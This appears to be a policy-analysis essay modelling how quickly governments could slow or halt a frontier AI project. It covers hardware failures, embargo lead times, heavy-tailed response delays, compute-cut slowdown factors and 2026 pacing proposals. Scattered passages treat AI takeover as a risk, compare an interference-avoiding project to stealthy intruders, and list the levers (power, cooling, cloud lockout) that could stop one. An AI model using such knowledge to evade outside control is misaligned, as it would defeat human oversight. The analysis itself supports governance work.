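A single broken GPU stops a typical large training job, so operators keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open language model on 60 servers, with four more as spares and hardware trouble almost every week. From Delta's records, Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need about 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. Without new spares, a project would have to take working servers from one job to keep another running.

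The links between servers and their network switches also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of these links fail each month. That is less than 1% a year, and most countries can probably find replacement cables. Chips are harder to repair. According to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an industry primer that relies heavily on interviews, manufacturers bond the memory to the processor, so one bad memory stack usually ruins the whole unit. Nvidia reportedly recovers about 60 of every 100 units that customers return. An embargoed project would lose that service, but at Delta's failure rates the loss would hardly affect it.

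Projects also depend on software from the chip's maker. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and updates to its drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its chips. Meta's Llama 3 training job stopped at least once a day for this kind of maintenance. The processor that manages tasks on each GPU failed 3,857 times on Delta's A100s but only three times, over a shorter period, on its H100s. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers as well as tighter hardware design. A project without updates could keep using its last working version, but it would be stuck with any bugs and security holes unless its own AI systems could write the fixes, which they might be able to do by this stage of the race.

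Poor cooling could do the most damage. On Titan, GPUs in the upper cages, where the air was warmer, failed sooner than those at the bottom. Newer equipment produces much more heat. A full rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips gives off more than 120 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling, so it needs liquid cooling. If a project couldn't replace pumps and other cooling parts, it would have to slow its chips down or switch some of them off, even if the chips still worked.

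### How far ahead companies order compute

The lag also depends on where in the supply chain outsiders step in. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to obtain computing power at different scales, from planning to use:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| GPUs of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
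| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If outsiders refuse new requests but let work already under way finish, the project keeps growing as planned for roughly the lead time. Refusing new chip orders takes about six months to have any effect, while seizing finished chips at the border works immediately. Blocking the machines that chip factories need takes about two years to have an effect, because delivery takes 12 to 18 months and the factory must then install the machines and learn to use them. In the standard example, outsiders who waited for an alarm before blocking those machines would almost certainly be too late.

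Long lead times also keep the project from getting around an embargo by building its own leading-edge factory, because that takes 4–5 years and the race would be over by then. The lead-time estimates are rough, though. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Epoch AI says robots and AI-designed projects might shorten lead times further, but calls this very speculative.

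Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, so growth in compute should slow as projects get bigger. An embargo takes away only the growth that would otherwise have happened, so it should have less effect when growth is slower. If planned growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a cut-off project would still have 61% of its planned compute after 12 months, nearly twice the share in the worked example.

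### Which supplies could stop a project?

Within the windows considered so far, withholding new chips can only slow a project down. If 9% of its chips failed each year, the project would take more than seven years to lose half of them, and it would still have 81% when the standard example's window closed. Even at GATE's higher failure rate, it would still have 45% at that point, and its software would have kept improving. Withholding spare parts and driver updates as well would speed up the decline but still only slow the project. Blocking chipmaking machines would also only slow it, and the slowdown would start later.

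Fully halting a project requires stopping it from using the chips it has already installed. A complete loss of cooling would do this, and so would cutting off electricity to a site that can't generate its own.

Some projects could also lose access to the chips they already use, because they don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Long contracts protect them in normal times, but a government could order these providers to lock the projects out, and the projects would lose the use of the chips within hours. Every major provider would have to comply, since one that refused could keep part of the research going. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so a government would have to act against the parent itself.

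## How do rare but very long delays change the odds?

The calculations so far have used a single value for the response lag, such as 12 or 25 months. But nobody knows in advance how long outsiders will take, and the cases above range from four days for the first banking sanctions on Russia to four and a half years for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A race model can account for this uncertainty by giving every possible lag a probability. The result is P(L < T), the probability that the lag is shorter than the window, instead of a yes or no. This section keeps the window fixed, though it is also uncertain and may depend on some of the same things as the lag.

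### Three shapes for the lag

The odds depend on how likely the very long lags are, and three common distributions treat those lags differently.

- The normal distribution is the familiar bell curve. Lags cluster around the middle, and very long ones practically never happen.
- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, so what counts is ratios, not differences. A lag of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as one of less than half the median.
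- A Pareto distribution has a minimum, and the chance that the lag exceeds t months is (minimum/t)^index. With an index of 2, doubling t always cuts the chance to a quarter.

In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart contrast the normal distribution, where most samples lie close to the mean, with heavy-tailed distributions, where samples often differ by orders of magnitude. The lognormal and the Pareto are heavy-tailed.

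For a lognormal, "spread" below means the standard deviation of the lag's natural logarithm. If the median is 12 months and the spread is 0.3, about two thirds of lags fall between 9 and 16 months. If the spread is 1, the same share falls between 4 and 33 months. All the distributions in this table have a median of 12 months:

| Distribution | Chance of more than 24 months | More than 60 months | More than 120 months |
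|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 4 months | 0.1% | practically none | practically none |
| Lognormal, spread 0.3 | 1% | practically none | practically none |
| Lognormal, spread 1 | 24% | 5% | 1% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 12.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The Pareto distribution's tail is heavier than the wide lognormal's only at lags beyond about 21 years. For races that last a few years, the width of the distribution matters more than its formula.

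### Why spread helps when the window is short

For a lognormal lag, the chance of a timely response is:

P(L < T) = Φ(ln(T/median)/spread)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a median delay of 12 months and a 6-month window, ln(6/12) is −0.69. Dividing by a spread of 0.3 gives −2.3, and 1% of the curve lies below that. Dividing by a spread of 1 gives −0.69, with 24% of the curve below it.

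| Window in months | Chance of success, spread 0.3 | Chance of success, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 24% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 13.4 (standard example at twice the pace) | 64% | 54% |
| 24 | 99% | 76% |
| 26.8 (standard example) | over 99% | 79% |
| 60 | practically certain | 95% |

A wider spread around the same median makes both very fast and very slow responses more common. If the window is shorter than the median, this raises the odds of responding in time, because a typical response is already too late and only the extra fast ones change the outcome. If the window is longer than the median, it lowers the odds, because a typical response already succeeds and the extra slow ones arrive too late.

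Outsiders might therefore want different plans for different windows. If they have 6 months, a procedure that reliably takes 12 months will finish too late, while a gamble that takes 5 months half the time and 5 years otherwise has an even chance of finishing in time. If they have 24 months, the reliable procedure is better.

The wide spread also makes the odds less sensitive to the project's speed. If growth in the standard example is twice as fast, the chance of success falls from over 99% to 64% with the narrow spread, but only from 79% to 54% with the wide one. Halving the median lag would exactly undo either loss, so outsiders also gain less from responding faster when the spread is wide.

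These figures hold the median at 12 months. If 12 months is the mean instead, a spread of 1 implies a median of only 7.3 months, because a few very long delays raise the mean. The chance of success in a 24-month window then rises from 76% to 88%. Someone who forecasts a response "in about a year" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the median or the mean.

A median of 12 months is probably optimistic. The middle totals from the dated cases were 16 to 25 months, even before the project had begun to run short of anything. With a median of 25 months, the chance of meeting the standard window is 59% with the narrow spread and 53% with the wide one. Treating the fast and slow totals for overlapping stages (2.1 and 35 months) as the 10th and 90th percentiles gives a spread of about 1.1. That is likely somewhat too wide, since every stage would have to be fast, or slow, at once, but 0.3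 looks much too narrow.

The formula also assumes that outsiders always act eventually. If there is a 20% chance that they never do, every figure in the table shrinks by a fifth, so the 76% becomes 61%. No window, however long, could then raise the chance of success above 80%.

### One stage usually causes an extreme delay

When delays have heavy tails, a response that takes far longer than normal is usually the result of one extremely slow stage rather than every stage being somewhat slow.

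If two independent stages each follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 3 months and an index of 2, and together they took 40 months, a split of 3 and 37 months is 47 times as likely as a split of 20 and 20. If both stages had the same normal distribution, the even split would be the most likely one. The Pareto result illustrates the principle of the single big jump, which says that a very long total delay usually comes from one very long stage. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) points out that the largest term dominates the sum for a broad class of distributions that includes both the lognormal and the Pareto.

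Rare but very long delays affect which delays are worth shortening. Suppose detection, decision and depletion together always take 9 months, while coordination time is lognormal with a median of 3 months and a spread of 1.5.

| Change | Median total in months | Chance of missing the 26.8-month window | Chance of more than 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12% | 2.9% |
| Halve the other three stages | 7.5 | 9% | 2.6% |
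| Halve coordination | 10.5 | 5% | 0.9% |

Halving the length of the coordination stage saves only 1.5 months in a typical case but prevents more than half of the failures. Halving the other three stages saves 4.5 months every time but barely reduces the chance of a very long delay, so a government that looked only at typical times would wrongly focus on those three.

Running the stages in parallel helps little against extreme delays, because the slowest stage still sets the total. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) uses a similar model for construction projects, in which the activity that most exceeds its slack determines how late the whole project is.

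Outsiders may not know which stage has the long tail, and if all four are equally likely to get stuck, fixing one removes only about a quarter of the danger. The stages may also not be independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how much dependence the principle allows. The principle fails in the extreme case where two stages always take equally long, because a long total then requires both to be long. The same doubts about the danger could similarly slow both the decision and the negotiations. Resolving those doubts would then shorten two stages, while better negotiating procedures would shorten only one.

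### The longer the wait, the longer it is likely to last

If nobody has acted 12 months after an alarm, the expected further wait depends on how delays are distributed. It shrinks as time passes if delays follow a normal distribution, but grows if they follow a Pareto distribution.

If 12 months pass without a response, the lag can't be shorter than that. The remaining possible lags still follow a Pareto distribution, but with a minimum of 12 months. With an index of 2, the mean is twice the minimum, so the expected total lag is 24 months and the expected further wait is 12 months. After 18 months without a response, the expected further wait is 18 months. For any index above 1, the expected further wait is the time already waited divided by (index − 1).

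This pattern is known as Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies it to how long alien civilisations might emit detectable signals. The paper also derives the converse, that if the expected remaining time is always proportional to the time already passed, the distribution must be a power law like the Pareto.

A long delay suggests a deeper obstacle, such as a dispute between allies or a lack of interest, because governments that were ready and willing would mostly have acted by now. The waiting itself does not slow them down.

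Meanwhile, the time left in the window keeps shrinking. The next table shows the chance that a response that hasn't come yet will still arrive in time, assuming the lag and the standard example's window start at the same moment. Each distribution has an initial median of 12 months.

| Months without a response | Months left in the window | Pareto, index 2 | Lognormal, spread 1 | Lognormal, spread 0.3 |
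|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.8 | 80% | 58% | 99% |
| 18 | 8.8 | 55% | 38% | 96% |
| 24 | 2.8 | 20% | 14% | 64% |

A response that is a year late is probably about to arrive under the narrow lognormal, but probably not under either of the other two distributions. Under those two, outsiders who planned around the original 12-month median should have changed their plans well before then. The expected further wait is a poor guide to the typical wait because a few extreme lags raise it. Under the Pareto, for example, half of the responses that haven't come by month 12 arrive within the next 5 months.

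These forecasts use only the time elapsed. If outsiders can see that a treaty needs just one more signature, they should rely on that instead.

### Why the average capability is infinite

A planner might also want to know how capable the project will be, on average, when the response takes effect. Suppose capability doubles every 6 months and the lag is lognormal with a median of 12 months and a spread of 1. Capability grows fourfold over the median lag, but the growth averaged over all possible lags is infinite.

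Long lags add to the average growth by their chance multiplied by the growth they allow. Lags over 60 months have a 5.4% chance and allow at least 1,024-fold growth, so they add at least 55 to the average. Lags over 120 months have a 1.1% chance but allow at least millionfold growth, which adds about 11,000. Lags over 240 months have a 0.14% chance and add 1.5 billion. The chance of a longer lag keeps falling, but capability grows faster than the chance falls, so the average is infinite.

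Mathematicians usually call a tail heavy if this kind of average is infinite at any constant growth rate, however slow. The average can also be infinite with a thin tail, such as that of an exponential distribution. If lags followed that distribution, average capability would be infinite once the mean lag exceeded 8.7 months. With the accelerating growth of the standard example, the average is undefined, because the curve goes to infinity at month 30 and there is an 18% chance that the lag runs longer than that.

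With a spread of 0.3, the average is infinite only because of lags longer than about eighty years, and growth would stop or change course long before such a lag ended. The result still shows that a computed average would depend almost entirely on where the analyst cut off the distribution, and nobody has data on that part of it.

Percentiles don't have this problem. A longer lag always means more capability, so the 90th percentile of capability is the capability at the 90th percentile of the lag. With a spread of 1, the project has grown more than 15-fold in one case out of four, more than about 150-fold in one out of ten, and more than 1,300-fold in one out of twenty. Those figures, and P(L < T), change very little if the analyst misjudges how likely century-long lags are.

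### Are real delays heavy-tailed?

The best-known argument that human delays have heavy tails comes from email. Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied the records of several thousand users in 2005. For one user, the density of reply times fell roughly as 1/t, so a reply was about a tenth as likely to come in a given minute at ten hours as at one hour.

Barabási explained this with a simple model. A person keeps a list of tasks, always does the most urgent one and then adds a new task with a random priority. Most tasks get done almost at once, but unimportant ones wait a very long time because more urgent ones keep arriving. A list of two tasks is enough to produce the heavy tail. If the person instead does tasks in order of arrival or at random, the tail is thin. He also found no correlation between the size of an email and the time taken to answer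 it, which suggests that priority matters more than the amount of work.

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral cast doubt on the power law in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, which reanalysed the same records of 3,188 accounts over 83 days. They removed duplicate messages and accounts that weren't used normally, such as bulk mailers. They also found that some of the plotted replies came in less than six seconds, about the fastest that two of the researchers could reply by typing "yes" without reading the message. Even when they gave the power law a 95% probability at the start, the data reduced it to zero. Two overlapping lognormals fitted the replies best, one typically peaking at about an hour and the other at about two days.

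An earlier *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* had also found that a lognormal fits much better. Johansen, in *Comment on A.-L. Barabasi, Nature 435 207-211 (2005)*, objects to the explanation rather than the fit, saying he doesn't know how to interpret a bell curve in the logarithm of time. But reply times are hard to measure from these data because the records don't show which emails are replies. Stouffer and colleagues also reject the priority model and conclude that nobody has yet explained the pattern.

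This dispute matters less for the race than for Barabási's theory. A lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed, so one stage still tends to cause the extreme delays, and the average capability is still infinite. Only the exact rule that the expected further wait equals the time already waited depends on a Pareto distribution.

Records of computer break-ins are closer to the detection stage. Investigators use "dwell time" to mean how long an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. In its yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google's incident-response firm Mandiant found that the median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days, but 12% of intrusions went unnoticed for more than six months and 6% for more than a year. If dwell times had followed an exponential distribution with the same median, fewer than one in ten million would have lasted a year.

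Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 breach reports filed in California. Companies took a median of 20 days to identify a breach, but the mean was 102 days and the longest took 3,140. Because of this skew, Xu and Nguyen call the mean an unreliable measure of risk. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) examined 150 incidents with exact discovery times, which ranged from 10 hours to six years. The mean was 198 days, and victims discovered 72% of the attacks within that time.

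Fitting a lognormal to the published figures gives a rough spread for each set:

| Delay | Median | Approximate spread |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that Mandiant investigated, until detection | 14 days | 2.1 |
| Californian breaches, until identification | 20 days | 1.8 |
| 150 incidents with exact times, until discovery | about 100 days (from the fit) | 1.2 |
| Californian breaches, from identification to notification | 44 days | 0.8 |

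All four are far above 0.3. The narrowest is for the time companies took to notify people after learning of a breach, which California law required them to do without unreasonable delay. The longest of those delays was 539 days. This suggests that a legal duty to act might make very long delays rarer, though other differences between finding a breach and reporting it could also explain why reporting times vary less.

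The lognormal is only an approximation. Fitted to the shares of intrusions that Mandiant reports for six months and a year, it predicts that 1% last five years or more, five times the share Mandiant found. The real tail may be thinner, or evidence of the longest intrusions may disappear. According to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) fits its data with a mixture of an exponential and a normal distribution, both thin-tailed. But the fit extends only to the longest delay observed, so it can't show how likely longer delays are.

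Some of the spread also comes from combining different kinds of attack. Ransomware gangs often announce themselves with a ransom note, while spies try to stay hidden. Mandiant puts the median for espionage at 122 days. An AI project that wanted to avoid interference would have more in common with the spies. But detection can improve. The share of intrusions lasting more than a year fell from 14% in 2020 to 6% in 2025.

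### How much do such data say about governments?

Email reply times and break-in records are fairly weak evidence of how long governments would take to respond. Answering an email takes one person and commits nobody else, whereas an embargo takes many officials who may disagree. Break-in records measure how long it takes to notice a problem, and they don't cover coordination between governments, which may well have the longest tail. The construction delays in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, which a lognormal also describes well, at least involve organisations that depend on each other, though builders have usually agreed on what they are building before they start.

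Barabási's priority model failed as an account of email, but it might describe a cabinet better. A warning about AI could wait for years because something more urgent was always ahead of it, even if the decision itself was not hard. The delay could then end abruptly if an emergency moved AI to the top of the list. No one seems to have tested the model on government decisions.

The break-in records also can't show whether a long delay at one stage tends to come with a long delay at another. Xu and Nguyen find that when a breach takes very long to identify, news of it also takes very long to reach the people affected. But they measure both times from the breach, so the second time includes the first, and the two would be correlated even if the stages were independent.

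Governments' records are too short to show how common very long delays are. If 5% of responses are disastrously slow, there is a 60% chance that ten past cases include none of them. Leaving out the cases where governments never acted makes long delays look even rarer. No one has measured the spread of the total lag, but around 1 is a reasonable working assumption, mainly because the few dated cases differ so much.

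## How much time does a partial slowdown buy compared with a full halt?

Outside action can slow a project's capability growth without stopping it. A partial slowdown can give outsiders most of the time they would gain from a full halt of the same length. If a restriction makes every gain take six times as long, the project makes two months' worth of progress in a year. Outsiders therefore gain ten months, compared with twelve from a full halt.

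Simulations from 2026 estimated the effect of a tenfold cut in R&D compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. In the median case, the same capability gain took about 6 times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This multiple is the slowdown factor, N. The simulations used a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff. N compares a project whose compute drops tenfold and then stays fixed with one whose compute stays fixed at the old level, so it leaves out whatever a project loses because its compute stops growing.

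### Why a tenfold cut doesn't slow progress tenfold

Progress does slow tenfold at first. Let E be the effective compute behind the project's best model. It grows by the amount of training computation per year (H) times the efficiency of the current software (Q):

dE/dt = H × Q

The growth rate of E, written g, is therefore H × Q/E. A tenfold cut immediately divides H by ten but leaves Q and E unchanged, so g falls to a tenth of its previous value.

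Growth then partly recovers. Software keeps improving, and for a while Q grows faster than E, so g rises again. The recovery ends when E grows as fast as Q.

How far g recovers depends on how fast software improves with fewer chips. The model sets the growth rate of Q equal to R/Q^b, where R is research effort. The difficulty parameter b, like β in Jones's growth model, determines how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Research effort depends mainly on the compute available for experiments. If that compute falls by a factor of c, R falls by a factor of c^e, where e is the research elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 3.2.

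Now compare the two projects at the same level of E, after the recovery. The restricted project has 1/c of the hardware and grows 1/N as fast. Since g = H × Q/E, its software must be c/N times as efficient as the other project's. It has reached the same capability with fewer chips and better software, but better software is harder to improve further, by a factor of (c/N)^b. Less research effort and harder problems together give the slowdown:

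N = c^e × (c/N)^b

Multiplying both sides by N^b gives N^(1+b) = c^(e+b), so:

N = c^((e+b)/(1+b))

If ideas never got harder to find (b = 0), N would be c^e, the fall in research effort. If they got harder extremely quickly, N would approach c, the full size of the cut.

### How solid is the factor of six?

In the simulations, N depends little on how capable the project is when the cut happens. With the other parameters at their medians, it stays between 5.2 and about 6. A cut two years before AI fully automates coding gives a median of about 5. The elasticity and the difficulty parameter matter more, as the formula shows for a tenfold cut:

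| Difficulty parameter (b) | N if e = 0.45 | N if e = 0.6 | N if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The AI Futures Project got its own estimate of the elasticity by polling AI researchers. The value of 0.45 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, whose model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Forethought's estimate for image recognition implies a b of about 0.7 if researchers don't get in each other's way. Together, these two values give an N of 4.8, well inside the simulated interval.

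*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's model to argue that METR overestimated AI's contribution to Anthropic's faster progress. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than 50%. He thinks this result favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

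A cut in compute might slow progress even more once AI does most of the research, because the automated researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. Because the exponents in Greenblatt's model add up to 1, a tenfold fall in both labour and experiments would reduce research effort tenfold, and N would be 10. The simulations give labour little weight at that stage because experiments are the bottleneck.

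In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) is more sceptical about what compute caps could achieve on their own. He catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining (the initial stage of training) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop each one. Among innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. If it keeps doubling, a fixed cap should at least become more restrictive over time.

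N also describes the project only after its growth has partly recovered, which can take years. Suppose software had been improving tenfold a year, the elasticity is 0.45 and ideas don't get harder to find. The cut reduces growth to 10% of its old rate. Growth then climbs to 17% after one year, 24% after two and 29% after three, and eventually approaches 35%. Throughout the first year the slowdown is about sixfold or more, although N is 2.8. The recovery would be faster if software had been improving faster before the cut.

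Another reason the simulations probably understate the slowdown is that they treat AI development as one continuous training run. Real companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips. On the other hand, the simulations cut experiments, automated researchers and training equally, and a project that could choose what to cut would slow down less.

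### How far a cut moves the end of the window

Suppose a cut takes effect at month L1. The project would have needed T − L1 more months to end outside leverage, and now it needs N times as many. The window therefore ends at:

L1 + N(T − L1)

In the standard example, where T is 26.8 months, a tenfold cut at month 12 moves the end of the window to about month 101. The same cut at month 24 moves it only to about month 41, because less than three months of the window is left to extend.

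The formula for N also covers milder cuts. Six is 10^0.78, so halving R&D compute gives an N of 2^0.78, or about 1.7. The table shows the month in which the window ends:

| Month of the cut | Compute halved (N = 1.7) | Tenfold cut, low estimate (N = 3.5) | Tenfold cut, median (N = 6) | Tenfold cut, high estimate (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 79 | 131 | 172 |
| 12 | 37 | 64 | 101 | 130 |
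| 18 | 33 | 49 | 71 | 88 |
| 24 | 29 | 34 | 41 | 46 |

An early mild cut gains nearly as much time as a late severe one. Halving compute at month 12 gains more than ten months, while a tenfold cut at month 24 gains just under fourteen. Halving compute at month 7 would gain as much as the tenfold cut at month 24. This matters because outsiders have the least evidence early on, when governments may be willing to impose only a mild cut.

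Outsiders could use the extra time to organise a stronger response. The middle estimates for detection, decision and coordination add up to 25 months, and a chip embargo then takes another 7.4 months to halve the project's planned compute. This takes more than 32 months in total, so the embargo would miss the original window. But if one government can halve the project's R&D compute at month 12, the window stays open until month 37, which is long enough for the embargo to take effect.

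The formula assumes that leverage expires when the project reaches a certain capability. If it expires for some other reason, such as a growing stock of hidden chips, slowing the research may not help.

The extra months also come mostly at the lower capability levels. After a tenfold cut at month 12, the next doubling takes almost 22 months instead of 3.6, while the tenth takes less than 5. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback of limiting R&D to a constant share of compute. It would rather have the time late in the takeoff, when going too fast is riskier and AI systems can contribute more to safety research. But the early months are also useful to governments that haven't yet agreed on a response.

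### A halt stops the clock only while it holds

A full halt of 12 months delays the end of the window by 12 months, whether it begins at month 12 or month 24. In the standard example, the window then closes shortly before month 39. A partial cut that stays in force until the window closes can add much more time. A tenfold cut adds 74 months if it begins at month 12, but only 14 if it begins at month 24.

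If a restriction slows progress by a factor of N from the start and lasts d months, it gains d × (1 − 1/N) months. A tenfold cut in compute therefore gains 83% as much time as a full halt of the same length (71% to 88% over the simulated interval), and halving compute gains 42%. So the severity of a restriction often matters less than how early it starts and how long it lasts. The exception is a project about to gain a decisive advantage, which a cut only delays.

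A halt may also be only partial in practice. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would rule out training any leading model. But people could still make the software more efficient, and companies might generate and store training data before the halt.

Restrictions in one country reduce its companies' lead. If they slow the leader's progress by a factor of N, an unrestricted rival following the same path six months behind catches up after 6/(1 − 1/N) months. That takes 6 months under a full halt, about 7 after a tenfold cut and about 14 if the leader's compute is halved. A country acting alone can therefore keep up a mild slowdown for much longer than a severe one, but it gains less from each month.

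### Does the project catch up afterwards?

Critics of pauses object that progress builds up while a halt lasts. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position seems like a blunder. He prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast development proceeds.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains how progress can build up during a halt. If a six-month halt applies only to large training runs, chips keep getting better and researchers keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, companies can train larger models with better algorithms, so for a time capability grows faster than it would have without the halt.

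The equations for E and Q show how strong this effect could be. Suppose hardware is fixed, software improves tenfold a year, and a halt stops training for six months but leaves research untouched. When the halt ends, the project is six months behind, but its software is 3.2 times as efficient as when training stopped, so E at first grows 3.2 times as fast as it did before the halt. Six months later the project is only about five weeks behind, and a year after the halt ends it is only 11 days behind. The lag shrinks because nearly all the training it missed would have used inferior software, and would soon have been a small part of E.

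AI Impacts is more doubtful in *Cruxes for overhang* that projects could catch up like this. It argues that rapid growth follows a restriction only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if they can then regain what they lost. A policy that stays in place or loosens gradually causes no sudden jump. Companies also learn from each training run, so a run that uses 10^28 arithmetic operations would go better if the company had done one a tenth as large the year before.

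A halt also slows research. Better models speed up research, earn revenue, attract staff and investors, and help produce training data, so a project that can't train new models loses some of these benefits. AI Impacts therefore thinks full catch-up is less realistic than it first seems, but it doesn't estimate how much of the lost time a project would regain and doubts that a good historical analogue exists. If the project regained half, a 12-month halt would delay it by 6 months, and the standard window would end just before month 33.

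Cutting all R&D compute leads to slower growth after the restriction ends than halting only training does, because the cut also slows research. In the sixfold case, the restricted project's software is 10/6, or about 1.7, times as efficient as that of an unrestricted project at the same capability. If it got its old chips back, it would at first grow 1.7 times as fast as the unrestricted project did at that level, compared with 3.2 times after the training halt. It would grow faster still if it had also accumulated new chips in the meantime.

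The timing of the catch-up matters too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* defines a "critical window" of capabilities, just before the dangerous ones, in which preparation is most effective. A halt that ends before AI reaches this window only delays its arrival there, and the catch-up may then carry the project through the window faster than normal. A restriction still in force during the window slows progress through it, which gives people more time to prepare.

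A growing backlog also makes restrictions harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper and more companies and countries can do it. Whoever breaks the limit then makes a bigger jump. The essay recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute with a progressive tax below it, plus a cap on individual training runs in case companies find ways around the other two.

### What the proposals of late 2026 would buy

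In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a small slowdown of this kind. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. This is compatible with the next model arriving six weeks later, as it may, because researchers keep experimenting in the meantime and its training then starts with better software. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley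 pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which might slow the company further.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. During this time a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how far such waits would push back a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, did the same for superintelligence:

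| Waiting period | Delay to an SAR (Lifland) | Delay to a TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has finished its waiting period, which is only slightly behind the newest. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time.

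Still, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days. A fixed wait sets a project back more as growth accelerates. In the standard example, capability rises by about a quarter in the first two months, so researchers limited to two-month-old models would lose little. In the last two months before the tenth doubling, capability more than quadruples. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a lag of perhaps nine months, counts it as an advantage that the rule has the largest effect if takeoff is fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might also accept such a rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

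Waiting periods usually allow training to continue. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company register each new version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety tests until the wait is over. The company could keep training the model during that time. She decided against blocking training too, partly because that would let algorithmic progress build up.

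Limits on R&D compute would buy much more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities R&D at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year alone most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

The formula for N gives nearly the same result. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, and the cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.3. Raising 4.3 to the power of 0.78 gives an N of 3.1. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for a TED-AI is July 2027, which is six months from January. Stretching those six months by a factor of 3.1 adds between 12 and 13 months.

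This calculation assumes the company's total compute stays fixed, but under a percentage cap, R&D compute can grow as the total grows. If the total grew 2.8-fold a year, a 15% share would provide as much R&D compute after about 17 months as the original 64% share did before the cap. To hold R&D compute at its initial capped level, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as an absolute amount.

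A cap also requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, classify it as capabilities work or not, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They admit that some jobs are hard to classify, since many experiments serve both safety and capabilities.

### Why the estimates differ so much

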